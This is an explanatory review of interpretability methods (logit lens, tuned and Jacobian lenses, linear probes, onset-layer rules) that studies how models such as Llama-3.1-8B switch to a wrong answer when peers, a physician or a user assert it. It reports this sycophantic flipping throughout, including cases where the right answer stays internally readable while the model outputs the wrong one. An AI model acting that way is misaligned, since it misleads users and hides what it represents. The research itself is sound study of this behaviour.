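# Detecting when a language model abandons its internal answer: logit-lens onset, frozen linear probes and accuracy below chance

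## Layers, answers and probes: the background

Language models that answer a question correctly on its own often switch to a wrong answer when the prompt says that someone favours it. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, measured this effect in three models. They took medical exam questions that each model got right and added one line saying that a board-certified physician favoured a particular wrong option. Accuracy on those questions fell to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, 29% for Qwen3-8B and 34% for Gemma-2-9B.

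A wrong output looks the same whether the model lost the right answer along the way or still carried it internally. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) studies groups of models that debate, and examines whether a model that gives in has changed its answer internally or only in what it states. A language model computes its output in a series of layers. If its weights are public, researchers can record the result of each layer and look for an answer there, mainly with two tools, the logit lens and the linear probe. The *internal answer* at a layer is the option that such a tool shows to be favoured there, whatever the model finally outputs. The term does not imply that the model believes that answer.

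The running example below comes from *Not Just RLHF*, in which Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, what Kant says is the only thing we can call good without qualification. The options were right action (A), good consequences (B), happiness (C) and a good will (D). The *clean prompt* contains only the question, and the model correctly answers D. The *pressured prompt* adds comments from three other language models, all arguing for A, and the model answers A. The *target answer* is the wrong option that the added text asserts, in this case A. A *flip* is a question that the model answers correctly on the clean prompt but with the target answer on the pressured prompt.

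### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector and refines these vectors layer by layer. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the Llama 3 8B model has 32 layers, vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

Each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from other positions in the text, and the feed-forward part (also MLP, for multilayer perceptron) then processes each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each adds something to it, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out in two steps:

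x_mid = x_(ℓ−1) + Attention_ℓ(the vectors at this and all earlier positions)

x_ℓ = x_mid + MLP_ℓ(x_mid)

Here x_ℓ is the vector at one token position after layer ℓ. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream*. At any depth it equals the original token vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Its value at a given layer and position is a *hidden state*. An 8B Llama model has 32 layers, so it has 33 hidden states at every position, one before the first layer and one after each layer.

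Because each layer only adds to the stream, what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. A later layer can also leave the old content in place and add a stronger signal for something else. Nobody can tell these two cases apart from the output alone, so the output can't establish that a model has "erased" an answer.

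Attention lets each position in a prompt draw on itself and earlier positions, but not later ones. This restriction is called causal masking, and *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains it for non-specialists. Only the last position therefore has access to the whole prompt, and the model predicts the next token from the hidden state there. Most readouts in this literature use that position.

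### From the last hidden state to a letter

After the last layer the model rescales the vector (the final normalisation) and multiplies it by the *output matrix*, also known as the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The result is a score, or logit, for every token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

z = W_U · norm(x_L)

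p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

W_U is the output matrix, x_L is the last hidden state, and z_i and p_i are the logit and the probability of token i. Dividing one probability by another cancels the sum, so for the Kant question p_D / p_A = exp(z_D − z_A), which depends only on the difference between the two logits. If either letter's logit is 2 higher, that letter is about 7.4 times as probable as the other. A fairly small change in the hidden state can therefore produce a confident wrong answer if it lies along the direction that separates the two letters. The logit lens applies the same decoding step to hidden states from earlier layers.

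### Why researchers use four-option questions

A correct free-text answer can begin in many ways and span several tokens. Lincroft and colleagues report that the word "Colosseum" takes four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A multiple-choice question reduces the answer to one letter at one position. All the main tokenizers in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a reliability audit of language models, represent each option letter as one token.

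The Kant question comes from Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a benchmark of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), who describe it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, end each prompt with "Answer:" and count the most probable of the four letters as the model's choice.

A chat model may not begin its reply with an answer letter. Kumarappan and Mujoo found that the probability of the first token was spread over openings such as "The", "Based" and "I". In their main experiments, they therefore end the prompt with "The correct answer is (", which leaves the model little to produce next except a letter. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) used a similar ending with DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, to stop the probability from spreading over several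 nearly identical tokens. Many researchers also rescale the four letter probabilities so that they sum to one. If a model gave 0.60 to D, 0.10 to A, 0.05 each to B and C, and the remaining 0.20 to other tokens, the rescaled value for D would be 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75.

This *forced-choice* set-up has a drawback: a model has to identify the right option and then the letter that goes with it. Lieberum and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model on MMLU. It scored 26% when they looked at the letters, which is close to guessing, and 32% when they looked at the text of the options. The 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% with letters and 65% with text. So a readout that finds no sign of the letter D does not show that the model has no information about Kant and the good will. The suffix also affects the results. Without it, Kumarappan and Mujoo still saw models give in more as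 more peers argued for the wrong answer, but the effect was weaker.

### How the clean and pressured prompts differ

Kumarappan and Mujoo used 400 MMLU questions on history, government and philosophy. They kept a question only if the model gave the correct letter a probability above 0.8 on the clean prompt, which rules out the explanation that the model could never answer it. They also fixed one target answer per question in advance and used it in every condition.

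The researchers' standard pressured prompt begins with the question and its options. Next is a response from each of three named models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B), asserting the target answer with a short argument for it. The prompt ends with a statement that all three agree. The researchers generated the arguments beforehand by telling each model that the wrong option was correct and asking for a persuasive explanation.

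For about 76% of the questions, Kumarappan and Mujoo found that the hidden state at layer 25 was closer to the typical clean state for the target answer than to the one for the correct answer. They count these questions as having switched to the target answer, so the 76% is already a kind of internal readout rather than a count of wrong letters.

The pressure was also less uniform than the design suggests. Another model audited the 1,200 arguments and classified 16.6% as accidentally arguing for the correct option. Excluding every question with such an argument raised the earlier figure to 85%.

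### Linear probes

The output matrix is only one way to read a hidden state. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that researchers train themselves, on hidden states whose correct label they know. For four options it computes

p(y | x) = softmax(Wx + b)

where x is the hidden state at one layer, W holds one direction per option and b is a constant per option. With 4,096 inputs and four outputs that makes 16,388 adjustable numbers. Training sets them so that the probe gives high probability to the correct letter, while the language model itself stays as it was. For the Kant question, a probe that works on the clean prompt outputs D. Researchers normally train a separate probe for each layer and plot accuracy against depth.

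Linear probing goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers. The paper compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and treats a probe as a test of whether information about some factor is present at that point. Its results support a narrower reading, that a probe measures how easily a linear classifier can extract the information. In ResNet-50, an image network, probe error fell from 99% at the input to 31% near the output, even though no later layer of such a network can hold more information about the picture than the picture itself does. (In a transformer, the last position can also gain information in later layers, because attention brings it in from earlier positions.) A failed probe therefore shows that one kind of classifier could not find the answer, but the answer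 may still be present.

High probe accuracy can also mislead. A linear classifier with 4,096 inputs can fit almost any labelling of 400 hidden states, including a random one, so accuracy on the training questions is not evidence that the states encode the answer. Joswin and colleagues split their questions into five parts and score each part with probes trained on the other four. An accurate probe shows that the answer can be read from the hidden states, but the model may not use it.

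### The chance floor

Interpreting a probe's accuracy requires knowing what a useless probe would score. If a probe's output is unrelated to the correct letter, its expected accuracy is the sum, over the four letters, of the probability that the probe outputs that letter times the share of questions for which that letter is correct. When the classes are balanced, every share is one quarter, so the sum is 25% however the probe distributes its outputs, even if it outputs C every time. This value is the *chance floor*. Hendrycks and colleagues give the same 25% as the random baseline for MMLU.

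Correct answers must be balanced across the answer letters. If D were correct for 40% of the questions and B for only 15%, a probe that always output D would score 40% and one that always output B would score 15%, though neither would contain any information about the right answer. Analysing only the flipped questions can itself upset this balance. Chance scores also vary more in small samples. With 400 questions, a useless probe will score within about four percentage points of 25% in 95 samples out of 100. With 68 questions, the size of the smallest group of flips in the probing analysis by Joswin and colleagues, the margin is about ten points.

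Calling chance accuracy a "floor" is slightly misleading, because accuracy can fall below it. A probe that output A whenever the correct answer was D, and made similarly regular mistakes on other questions, would score zero even though its outputs contained a good deal of information about the correct answers.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* changes hidden states, whereas probes and the logit lens only read them. Researchers save a hidden state from a run on one prompt, then run the model on a second prompt, overwrite the corresponding hidden state with the saved one, and see how the output changes. In the Kant example, they could copy the layer-16 state from the clean run into the pressured run. If the probability of D rises back towards its clean value, the copied state was enough to restore the correct answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation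 patching*, stress that copying in the opposite direction is a different test. If copying the pressured state into the clean run makes the model lose the correct answer, the state it replaced was necessary for that answer, but neither result implies the other.

### What the readouts are meant to settle

For the Kant question, four things could have happened between the pressured prompt and the letter A. The model may never have reached D in that run, although it does on the clean prompt. It may have reached D and then lost it, so that the later layers favour no option. The target answer may have replaced D. Or D may still be readable inside the model while it outputs A.

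These possibilities are harder to distinguish in a network than in theory. A hidden state with 4,096 dimensions can hold both a strong signal for A and a weaker trace of D, and a given readout may pick up only the first. Joswin and colleagues conclude from their probes that the physician's opinion actively erases the correct answer. Ni and Zou looked instead for a fact that the answer depends on, such as Spain in a question about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. In three of the four models in their main test, that fact remained clearly readable after the model had gone along with its peers' wrong answer. The two findings do not strictly conflict, since a model can lose the answer while retaining a fact it depends on.

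Joswin and colleagues place the wrong answer after the question, as do Kumarappan and Mujoo in their standard condition. Under causal masking, no position can draw on later text, so the hidden states over the question are identical in the clean and pressured runs as long as both prompts open with the same words. A claim that pressure has removed the correct answer can therefore only concern the positions after the question, and in practice it concerns the last one, where the readouts are taken.

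## Reading a model's answer at each layer with the logit lens

A transformer normally applies its output matrix only after the last layer. In 2020 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist applied it to the hidden states of GPT-2 at every layer. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) recount in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the decoded predictions moved fairly steadily towards the model's final answer. This method, called the *logit lens*, requires no training, and a single run of the model supplies all the hidden states it needs.

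### From a hidden state to four probabilities

For the Kant question, researchers would read the last position of the prompt, just after "The correct answer is (". At layer 16, for instance, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take the hidden state x_16 at that position.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to it.
3. Multiply the result by the output matrix, z_16 = W_U · norm(x_16), which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
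4. Keep only the logits for A, B, C and D, and apply the softmax to those four, so that their probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the four logits were 3.0 for A, 1.0 for B, 1.5 for C and 4.0 for D. Step 4 would give D 67%, A 25%, C 5% and B 3%. If A and D had swapped logits by layer 20, the lens would show a switch from the correct answer to the target answer.

After the last layer the lens gives the model's real output, because the calculation is the same. At an earlier layer it gives the output that the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing. Belrose and colleagues make this explicit by writing the last hidden state as

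x_L = x_ℓ + (everything that the layers after ℓ add)

and setting the second term to zero. The later layers do add something, of course, so a lens reading is not a forecast. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

Comparing two letters is simpler still. In Llama models the final normalisation divides the hidden state by its overall size and multiplies each coordinate by a fixed, learned weight. The gap between D and A is therefore

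z_D − z_A = (w_D − w_A) · (g ⊙ x_ℓ) / size(x_ℓ)

where w_D and w_A are the output matrix's directions for the two letters, g holds the learned weights and ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. Dividing by the size changes how large the gap is but not which letter leads. In effect, the lens compares every layer's hidden state with one fixed direction. That makes the layers easy to compare, but if the network represents the answer along some other direction early on, the lens will miss it.

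### Right answers that fade after false examples

*Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) describes in detail, layer by layer, how language models abandon a correct answer. Each prompt listed up to 40 labelled examples of a classification task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and ended with a new case for the model to classify. The prompts contained no arguments or experts.

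One version had correct labels, while in the other the researchers permuted the labels by a fixed rule, so that every class carried another class's label. In their toy task, every vegetable in a prompt might be labeled "sport". A model that follows such examples makes predictable errors rather than the random errors of a confused model. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, made predictable errors. On tasks with more than two labels, it chose the permuted label about twice as often after 40 examples as it had at the start.

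Halawi and colleagues ran 11 models on 14 datasets and decoded the answer at every layer. They scored the answers by *calibrated accuracy*, which in a two-class task is how often the correct label's probability exceeds that label's median probability across the dataset. A constant bias towards one label therefore does not affect the score.

With right labels, accuracy tended to rise with depth. With permuted labels it followed a similar path through the early layers, then split off and declined. In GPT-J the split came between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, in Pythia-6.9B at layer 9 and in Llama-2-7B at layers 13 to 17. To see what the later layers contributed, the researchers compared the full model with a version cut off partway through. These are the average accuracies for three of the models:

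| Model | Cut off after layer | Permuted labels, cut off | Permuted labels, full model | Right labels, cut off | Right labels, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 30 | 44.6% | 42.0% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| GPT-J | 16 | 47.7% | 37.4% | 64.0% | 65.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 32 | 46.1% | 45.2% | 62.2% | 61.7% |

GPT-J is by far the clearest case. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gain for GPT-NeoX could easily be noise. Even in GPT-J, much of the drop in accuracy caused by the false examples had already occurred by layer 16. The lens worked well at that layer, scoring 64% with correct labels, but it scored 16 points lower with permuted labels. Accuracy fell by another 10 points in the remaining layers.

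*Overthinking the Truth* also tested a sentiment task with the labels "Positive" and "Negative" replaced by "A" and "B". When the prompt contained false examples, decoding from earlier layers was more accurate than chance with the original labels but not with the letters. The letters in an MMLU question are also arbitrary, because only the prompt connects D with a good will. A lens restricted to letters may therefore miss the right answer in the early layers even if the network has already identified it.

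*In-Context Fixation* (2026) found a sharper collapse when it applied the lens to Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model, with misleading example labels and in a control condition. Accuracy reached about 100% in both conditions at layers 9 to 11. By layer 14 it had dropped to 0% with the misleading labels and 49% in the control. Because the control also lost about half its accuracy, the misleading labels can't account for the whole fall.

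In both experiments, the false labels belong to other cases, and nothing in the prompt asserts a wrong answer to the question the model must answer. A user who states a wrong answer applies more direct pressure, and the curves look different in that setting.

### When the right answer never takes the lead

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models MMLU questions preceded by a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", in which the suggested answer was always wrong. The models agreed with the user 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers then read the answer at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

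Instead of probabilities, they used a *Decision Score*. For an option x with lens logit l_x, it is

DS(x) = (l_x − min) / (max − min + ε)

where min and max are the lowest and highest of the four letters' logits, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The leading option scores 1 and the last option scores 0.

The Decision Score makes layers with very different logits comparable, but it keeps only the order and relative spacing of the options, not the size of the lead. A Decision Score curve therefore doesn't show how confident the readout is. If the logits are 2.3 for A, 2.2 for D, 2.1 for B and 2.0 for C, A scores 1 and D scores 0.67, although their probabilities among the four letters are close, at 29% and 26%. Logits of 12, 8, 4 and 0, in the same order, give the same scores, but A then has a probability of 98% and D has 2%.

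In Llama, the clean and pressured curves were similar through layers 1 to 10, with neither the correct answer nor the user's answer strongly favoured. They separated at around layers 16 to 19, where the correct answer became favoured on clean prompts and the user's answer on pressured prompts. Wang and colleagues put the turning point at about layer 19. Kumarappan and Mujoo used a four-letter lens on the same model and, by their own rule, put the start of the switch slightly earlier, between layers 14 and 17 in five of their conditions.

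Wang and colleagues report that under pressure the model never strongly preferred the correct answer at any layer, and they conclude that the opinion prevents such a preference from emerging. If so, "abandon" is the wrong word for these runs, because the model reaches D on the clean prompt and a different answer on the pressured one, without first reaching D and then dropping it. This differs from the rise and fall that Halawi and colleagues saw.

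The clean curves support this reading. When the prompt contained no opinion, the lens picked up the correct answer in the same model at the same layers, so it was capable of showing one there. But the model could still have formed a preference earlier, in a form the lens can't read. Averaging could also hide a brief preference. If the model briefly favoured the right answer at different layers on different questions, the averaged curve could look flat.

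The order of the opinion and the question may matter too. Wang and colleagues put the opinion first, so it could influence the hidden states at every position of the question. Their finding that the model does not form a right answer may not hold for prompts that put the pressure after the question, as Kumarappan and Mujoo's standard prompt does.

The same researchers also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the complete lens outputs of the clean and pressured runs. This measure is zero for identical probability distributions and grows as they move apart. For Llama-3.1-8B, it stayed negligible through the early and middle layers, rose sharply near the end and peaked at around layer 23. Because the peak came after the turning point at layer 19, they describe two stages, in which the preference between the answers shifts first and the model's representations then diverge more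 deeply.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because the Decision Score compares four letters, whereas the divergence, as Wang and colleagues define it, covers every token the model could produce. If the four letters hold 1% of the probability in both runs and nothing else changes, even a complete reversal among them would add only a hundredth of the divergence that a comparison of the letters alone would show. The delay could simply reflect the letters' small share of the probability in the middle layers. The location of the peak is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues place the maximum at layer 32, the model's last, when they choose a layer for their interventions.

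### Where the lens misleads

The logit lens relies on every layer's hidden states being in the format that the output matrix decodes. Belrose and colleagues found that they often aren't. The further apart two layers are, the more their hidden states differ in statistical structure, and a few coordinates with very large variance can dominate some layers and not others. The lens failed to produce plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the small OPT model. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT, it often decoded the token the model had just read instead of a likely next one.

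The logit lens can be biased even where its output makes sense. Belrose and colleagues compared the lens's average prediction over many positions with the model's average final prediction. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differed by only 0.0068 bits.

A bias like this could put A ahead in the middle layers whatever the right answer is. If A were also the target answer, the bias would look like an early effect of pressure. Comparing clean and pressured prompts at the same layer cancels any constant bias, and so does balancing the letters. Neither cancels a bias that changes with the prompt, which it might do here because pressured prompts are longer and worded differently.

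Restricting the readout to four letters can also make tiny differences in probability look like a clear preference. Suppose the lens gives D a probability of 0.0006, A 0.0002, and B and C 0.0001 each. After rescaling, D has 60%, even though the lens gives 99.9% of the probability to tokens that are not answers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), which examines fake-news detectors that answer A or B, notes that the top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word. Its full-vocabulary and letters-only measures agreed on the large effects, but the sign of one small effect was not robust. Plotting the letters' combined probability next to the rescaled curves would show from which layer the comparison is meaningful.

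A chat template separates the turns of a conversation with special markers, and at the end of the prompt the model predicts how its reply begins. Unless a suffix such as "The correct answer is (" forces a letter, a lens at that position would mostly track the choice of an opening word. Formatting positions may also carry unusual content. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) trained an experimental readout that turns hidden states of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 into short phrases. The phrases continued the text at most positions, but at full stops, line breaks and the tags that close a message, they were often comments on the situation. The readout is a different tool from the logit lens, but this finding is a reason not to treat template markers as ordinary tokens.

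The logit lens reads a model's activations without changing them, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes its evidence as correlational. A rising curve for A does not establish that later layers use the signal measured with the lens.

### The tuned lens as a repair

Belrose and colleagues designed the *tuned lens* to correct for the changing format. Before decoding a hidden state, it passes the state through a learned translation for that layer:

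TunedLens_ℓ(x_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ x_ℓ + b_ℓ)

The matrix A_ℓ converts the layer's format into the one used at the end of the network, and the vector b_ℓ represents what the later layers add on average. Setting A_ℓ to the identity and b_ℓ to zero gives the ordinary logit lens, and training starts from these values.

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to bring the decoded distribution as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the model's own final output. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, each layer has about 16.8 million adjustable values, roughly a thousand times as many as a four-option linear probe. However, the tuned lens is trained on ordinary text and the model's predictions for that text, without the correct answers, so training does not reward it for working out an answer that the model itself would not give.

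On the measures Belrose and colleagues chose, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better. It also seems to rely on features that influence the model's output. When features were removed in one layer of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model's output had a correlation of 0.89. A tuned lens trained on a base model also worked well on the fine-tuned version of that model, which helps because most studies of pressure use fine-tuned chat models.

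The researchers used this tool to repeat the false-example experiment on BLOOM and two GPT-Neo models, where the logit lens had been unusable. Accuracy with incorrect labels peaked at roughly 40 to 45% in an early layer and fell to the random baseline by the last layer. This is good evidence that the fading answer in *Overthinking the Truth* was not an artefact of the logit lens.

But the training objective can make the tuned lens show the final answer at layers where the logit lens shows an intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues tested both lenses on questions with a known, unstated intermediate step. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify "Mars" from a description and then give the answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards. The logit lens produced meaningless fragments until 58%, then showed "Mars" and later "red". In roughly the first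 third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage came entirely from the constant b_ℓ, so its better predictions there did not depend on the input.

On the pressured version of the Kant question, a lens trained to anticipate the final output may show A too early and hide layers in which D was ahead. The results on BLOOM and GPT-Neo show that this doesn't always happen, but an early A on a tuned lens is still weak evidence that the model never favoured D.

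Gurnee and colleagues propose a third version, the *Jacobian lens*. It replaces the later layers with a matrix J_ℓ that describes how a small change in a hidden state at layer ℓ alters the final hidden states, averaged over 1,000 prompts and over the current and later positions. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity. In six sets of prompts, the Jacobian lens found intermediate concepts most reliably, followed by the logit lens and then the tuned lens. When the researchers instead measured agreement with the model's next-token prediction, the tuned lens was best and the Jacobian lens worst through most of the network.

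The method may not work as well in small, older models. The forum post *J Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the method performed worse than the plain logit lens at all 11 layers tested. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each text improved its median rank in the early layers from 8,320 to about 400, still roughly a hundred times worse than the logit lens's rank.

### How much the choice of lens changes the result

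For coarse questions about a model's answer, choosing the plain or the tuned lens has often made little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) swapped one for the other on 100 yes-or-no questions and found no sign of a significant effect on its results, though this was an exploratory check with one training run per lens. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) used both to classify whether a model favoured the correct answer at each step of its reasoning, and the two classifications matched in at least 99.2% of cases. But the tuned lens was trained on only 30 examples, so it may not have differed much from the plain one.

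Differences can be larger on other data, and they don't always favour the tuned lens. *LatentLens* (2026) applied both lenses to the image inputs of language models that can process images. It tested four pairings of language model and image encoder. The tuned lens beat the logit lens in one pairing, by 1.8 percentage points, and did worse in the other three. In one of those three, it lost 31 to 44 points at layers 24 to 31. A tuned lens can therefore do harm in the late layers, where the logit lens needs the least correction.

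*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* also compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a different prompt and has the model describe it in words. Across 8,864 reasoning steps, the two methods agreed 75.6% of the time in the middle layers. In nearly all the disagreements, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the logit lens did not, while the reverse happened in 0.0% of mid-layer cases. This comparison suggests that the logit lens misses many correct answers but seldom reports one that isn't there.

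Patchscopes is also an imperfect standard. At the final layers, it agreed with the logit lens on only 74.7% of steps, even though the logit lens there matches the model's output more than 99% of the time. Patchscopes may be recovering a correct answer that the model holds but does not output, or the model may be working out the answer anew from the second prompt. If the logit lens shows no sign of D on the pressured Kant question, D may still be in the hidden state.

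## How the onset layer is defined

A lens curve covers 30 or more layers, but papers usually summarise it with one number, the *onset layer*. This is the first layer at which the target answer overtakes the correct one under a stated rule. For the pressured Kant question, Kumarappan and Mujoo put it at layer 17, where A first becomes more probable than D. Another rule could give a different layer for the same curve. The onset layer marks only where the readout changes, so interventions are needed to test whether that layer causes the flip.

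### The rules in use

Most rules start from the gap between two probabilities at each layer:

g(ℓ) = P_ℓ(target) − P_ℓ(correct)

The gap is negative while D leads and positive once A leads, so the simplest definition of onset is the first layer with a positive gap. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) tracks a similar sign change with a tuned lens, using logits instead of probabilities. It compares the model's answer on the unbiased prompt with its answer on the biased prompt. The unbiased answer may be wrong, so the sign change does not always mean that the model has abandoned a correct answer.

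A bare crossing can come from a tiny fluctuation, and later layers can reverse it. Researchers therefore often require the lead to have a minimum size and to persist. Kumarappan and Mujoo use a *three-layer rule*:

onset = smallest ℓ for which g(ℓ), g(ℓ+1) and g(ℓ+2) all exceed 0.03

They do not write out the gap as a formula, but their Kant example implies target minus correct.

Joswin and colleagues require a *lasting lead* and call the result the "peak layer":

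onset = smallest ℓ for which g(k) ≥ 0.05 at every layer k from ℓ to the last

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applies the same "from here on" logic to the steps of a written chain of reasoning. A model counts as committed at a step only if its direct answer is correct there and at every later tested step. Under this strict standard, no combination of models had more than 18.8% of its traces stably correct halfway through the reasoning, or more than 44.4% at 80% of the way through.

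Halawi and colleagues, who studied false examples, use a *half-of-final rule*. Their gap compares accuracy on two kinds of prompt:

G(ℓ) = accuracy with right labels − accuracy with permuted labels

critical layer = smallest ℓ for which G(ℓ) ≥ G(L) / 2

Here L is the last layer. G compares two prompts, so it can grow while accuracy on the misleading prompt stays flat if accuracy on the other prompt improves. G therefore shows where the two runs diverge, which may not be where a wrong answer first ranks highest.

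Wang and colleagues read a turning point off their Decision Score curves and state no threshold. The score rescales the four letters' logits to run from 0 to 1, so it doesn't show how large one letter's lead is. A crossing that looks clear on the score can therefore involve a probability difference too small to meet the three-layer rule.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, date the model's choice on clean prompts. They rank the four letters by logit at each layer and average, over all questions, the rank r of the letter that the model finally chooses. Their layer is the one with the steepest fall in that average:

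hard decision layer = the ℓ that maximises r(ℓ−1) − r(ℓ)

The paper's printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would select the largest rise, but the text and results describe a fall.

### One curve under different rules

Suppose the gap for a pressured prompt develops as follows and stays at 0.50 until the last layer:

| Layer | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
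|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The target first leads at layer 13. A threshold of 0.03 alone gives layer 14, but the gap falls back to 0.02 at layer 15, so the three-layer rule gives layer 16. From layer 17 onward, the gap stays at or above 0.05. It first exceeds 0.25, half its final value, at layer 19, and its largest single-layer increase also ends there. The onset therefore ranges from layer 13 to layer 19, depending on the definition.

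The rules give different onset layers because the gap rises gradually. If the gap were 0.00 up to layer 16 and 0.50 from layer 17 on, every rule would give layer 17. So agreement between the rules on one curve is evidence of an abrupt change.

Fixed thresholds also make the onset layer depend on the size of the gap as well as its timing. If every gap in the table were divided by ten, the three-layer rule would move from layer 16 to 20 and the lasting-lead rule from 17 to 21, although the shape of the curve would not change. The half-of-final rule would still give 19. This matters for the comparison by Halawi and colleagues, because GPT-J's final accuracy gap was 0.28 with permuted labels but only 0.12 when half the labels were correct. Their rule therefore uses thresholds of 0.14 and 0.06. When the final gap is close to zero, however, half of it is little more than noise.

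The persistence requirements also have weaknesses. A dip to 0.04 at layer 30 would move the lasting-lead onset from 17 to 31, while the three-layer onset would stay at 16. But a lead counts under the three-layer rule even if it disappears after three layers. Three consecutive layers are also weaker evidence than three independent measurements, because each layer adds to the previous hidden state, so neighbouring readings tend to be similar.

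Two papers can use the same rule and still measure different things. Kumarappan and Mujoo restrict the lens to the four letters. If another team used probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and the four letters together held 4% at some layer, the gap there could not reach 0.05, however clearly A led D. Layer numbers can also differ. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, reads each layer twice, before the attention part and before the feed-forward part. Some researchers count layers from zero and others from one, so a one-layer difference between papers may come only from the numbering.

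### What the published onsets agree on

The table lists onset layers for models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. Those from Aravindan and Kejriwal come from clean prompts, and all the others come from pressured ones.

| Model | Study | Rule | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Kumarappan and Mujoo | above 0.03 for three layers | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Joswin and colleagues | lasting lead of 0.05 | 17 |
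| Llama-3.1-8B | Wang and colleagues | read off the curve | about 19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Aravindan and Kejriwal | steepest fall in rank | 18 (23 on one dataset) |
| Mistral-7B | Kumarappan and Mujoo | above 0.03 for three layers | 18–19 |
| Mistral-7B | Aravindan and Kejriwal | steepest fall in rank | 20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Kumarappan and Mujoo | above 0.03 for three layers | 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Joswin and colleagues | lasting lead of 0.05 | 28 |
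| Qwen3-8B | Joswin and colleagues | lasting lead of 0.05 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Wang and colleagues | read off the curve | 22 |
| Qwen3-4B | Aravindan and Kejriwal | steepest fall in rank | 25 |

The three results for Llama under pressure agree closely, even though the pressure came from peer models in one study, a physician in another and the user in the third. If the curve were gradual, the rules could easily have given onset layers that were further apart, so the switch in Llama is probably fairly abrupt.

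It is less clear that the agreement reflects the effect of pressure. On the three datasets where Aravindan and Kejriwal found layer 18, the lens's accuracy on clean prompts was 24 to 28% before that layer, about chance, and 45 to 63% from that layer onwards. Kumarappan and Mujoo found a similar jump, from 40.8% at layer 14 to 79.5% at layer 19, with probes trained on clean prompts without the answer suffix. So before roughly layer 15, these readouts show little sign of D for A to overtake. Pressure could act at layer 5 or at layer 15 and, in either case, first appear at layer 17, because that is where the model's answer becomes readable as a letter.

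The onset is not completely fixed, however. Kumarappan and Mujoo find it at layer 14 or 16 instead of 17 when the peer answers arrive as the output of a software tool. A better test would apply the same rule to the rise of the correct answer on clean prompts and the rise of the target on pressured ones. If both rises began at the same layer, the onset would be informative about the answer letters but would reveal little about the pressure.

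The onset for Gemma-2-9B is layer 10 in one study and layer 28 in the other. The studies also used different questions and different pressure, so the rules may not fully explain the gap. But the three-layer rule doesn't require the target answer's lead to last, and here it probably didn't. Gemma switched to the target answer on only 15.2% of questions in Kumarappan and Mujoo's standard condition, which is hard to reconcile with the target keeping an average lead through the last layer.

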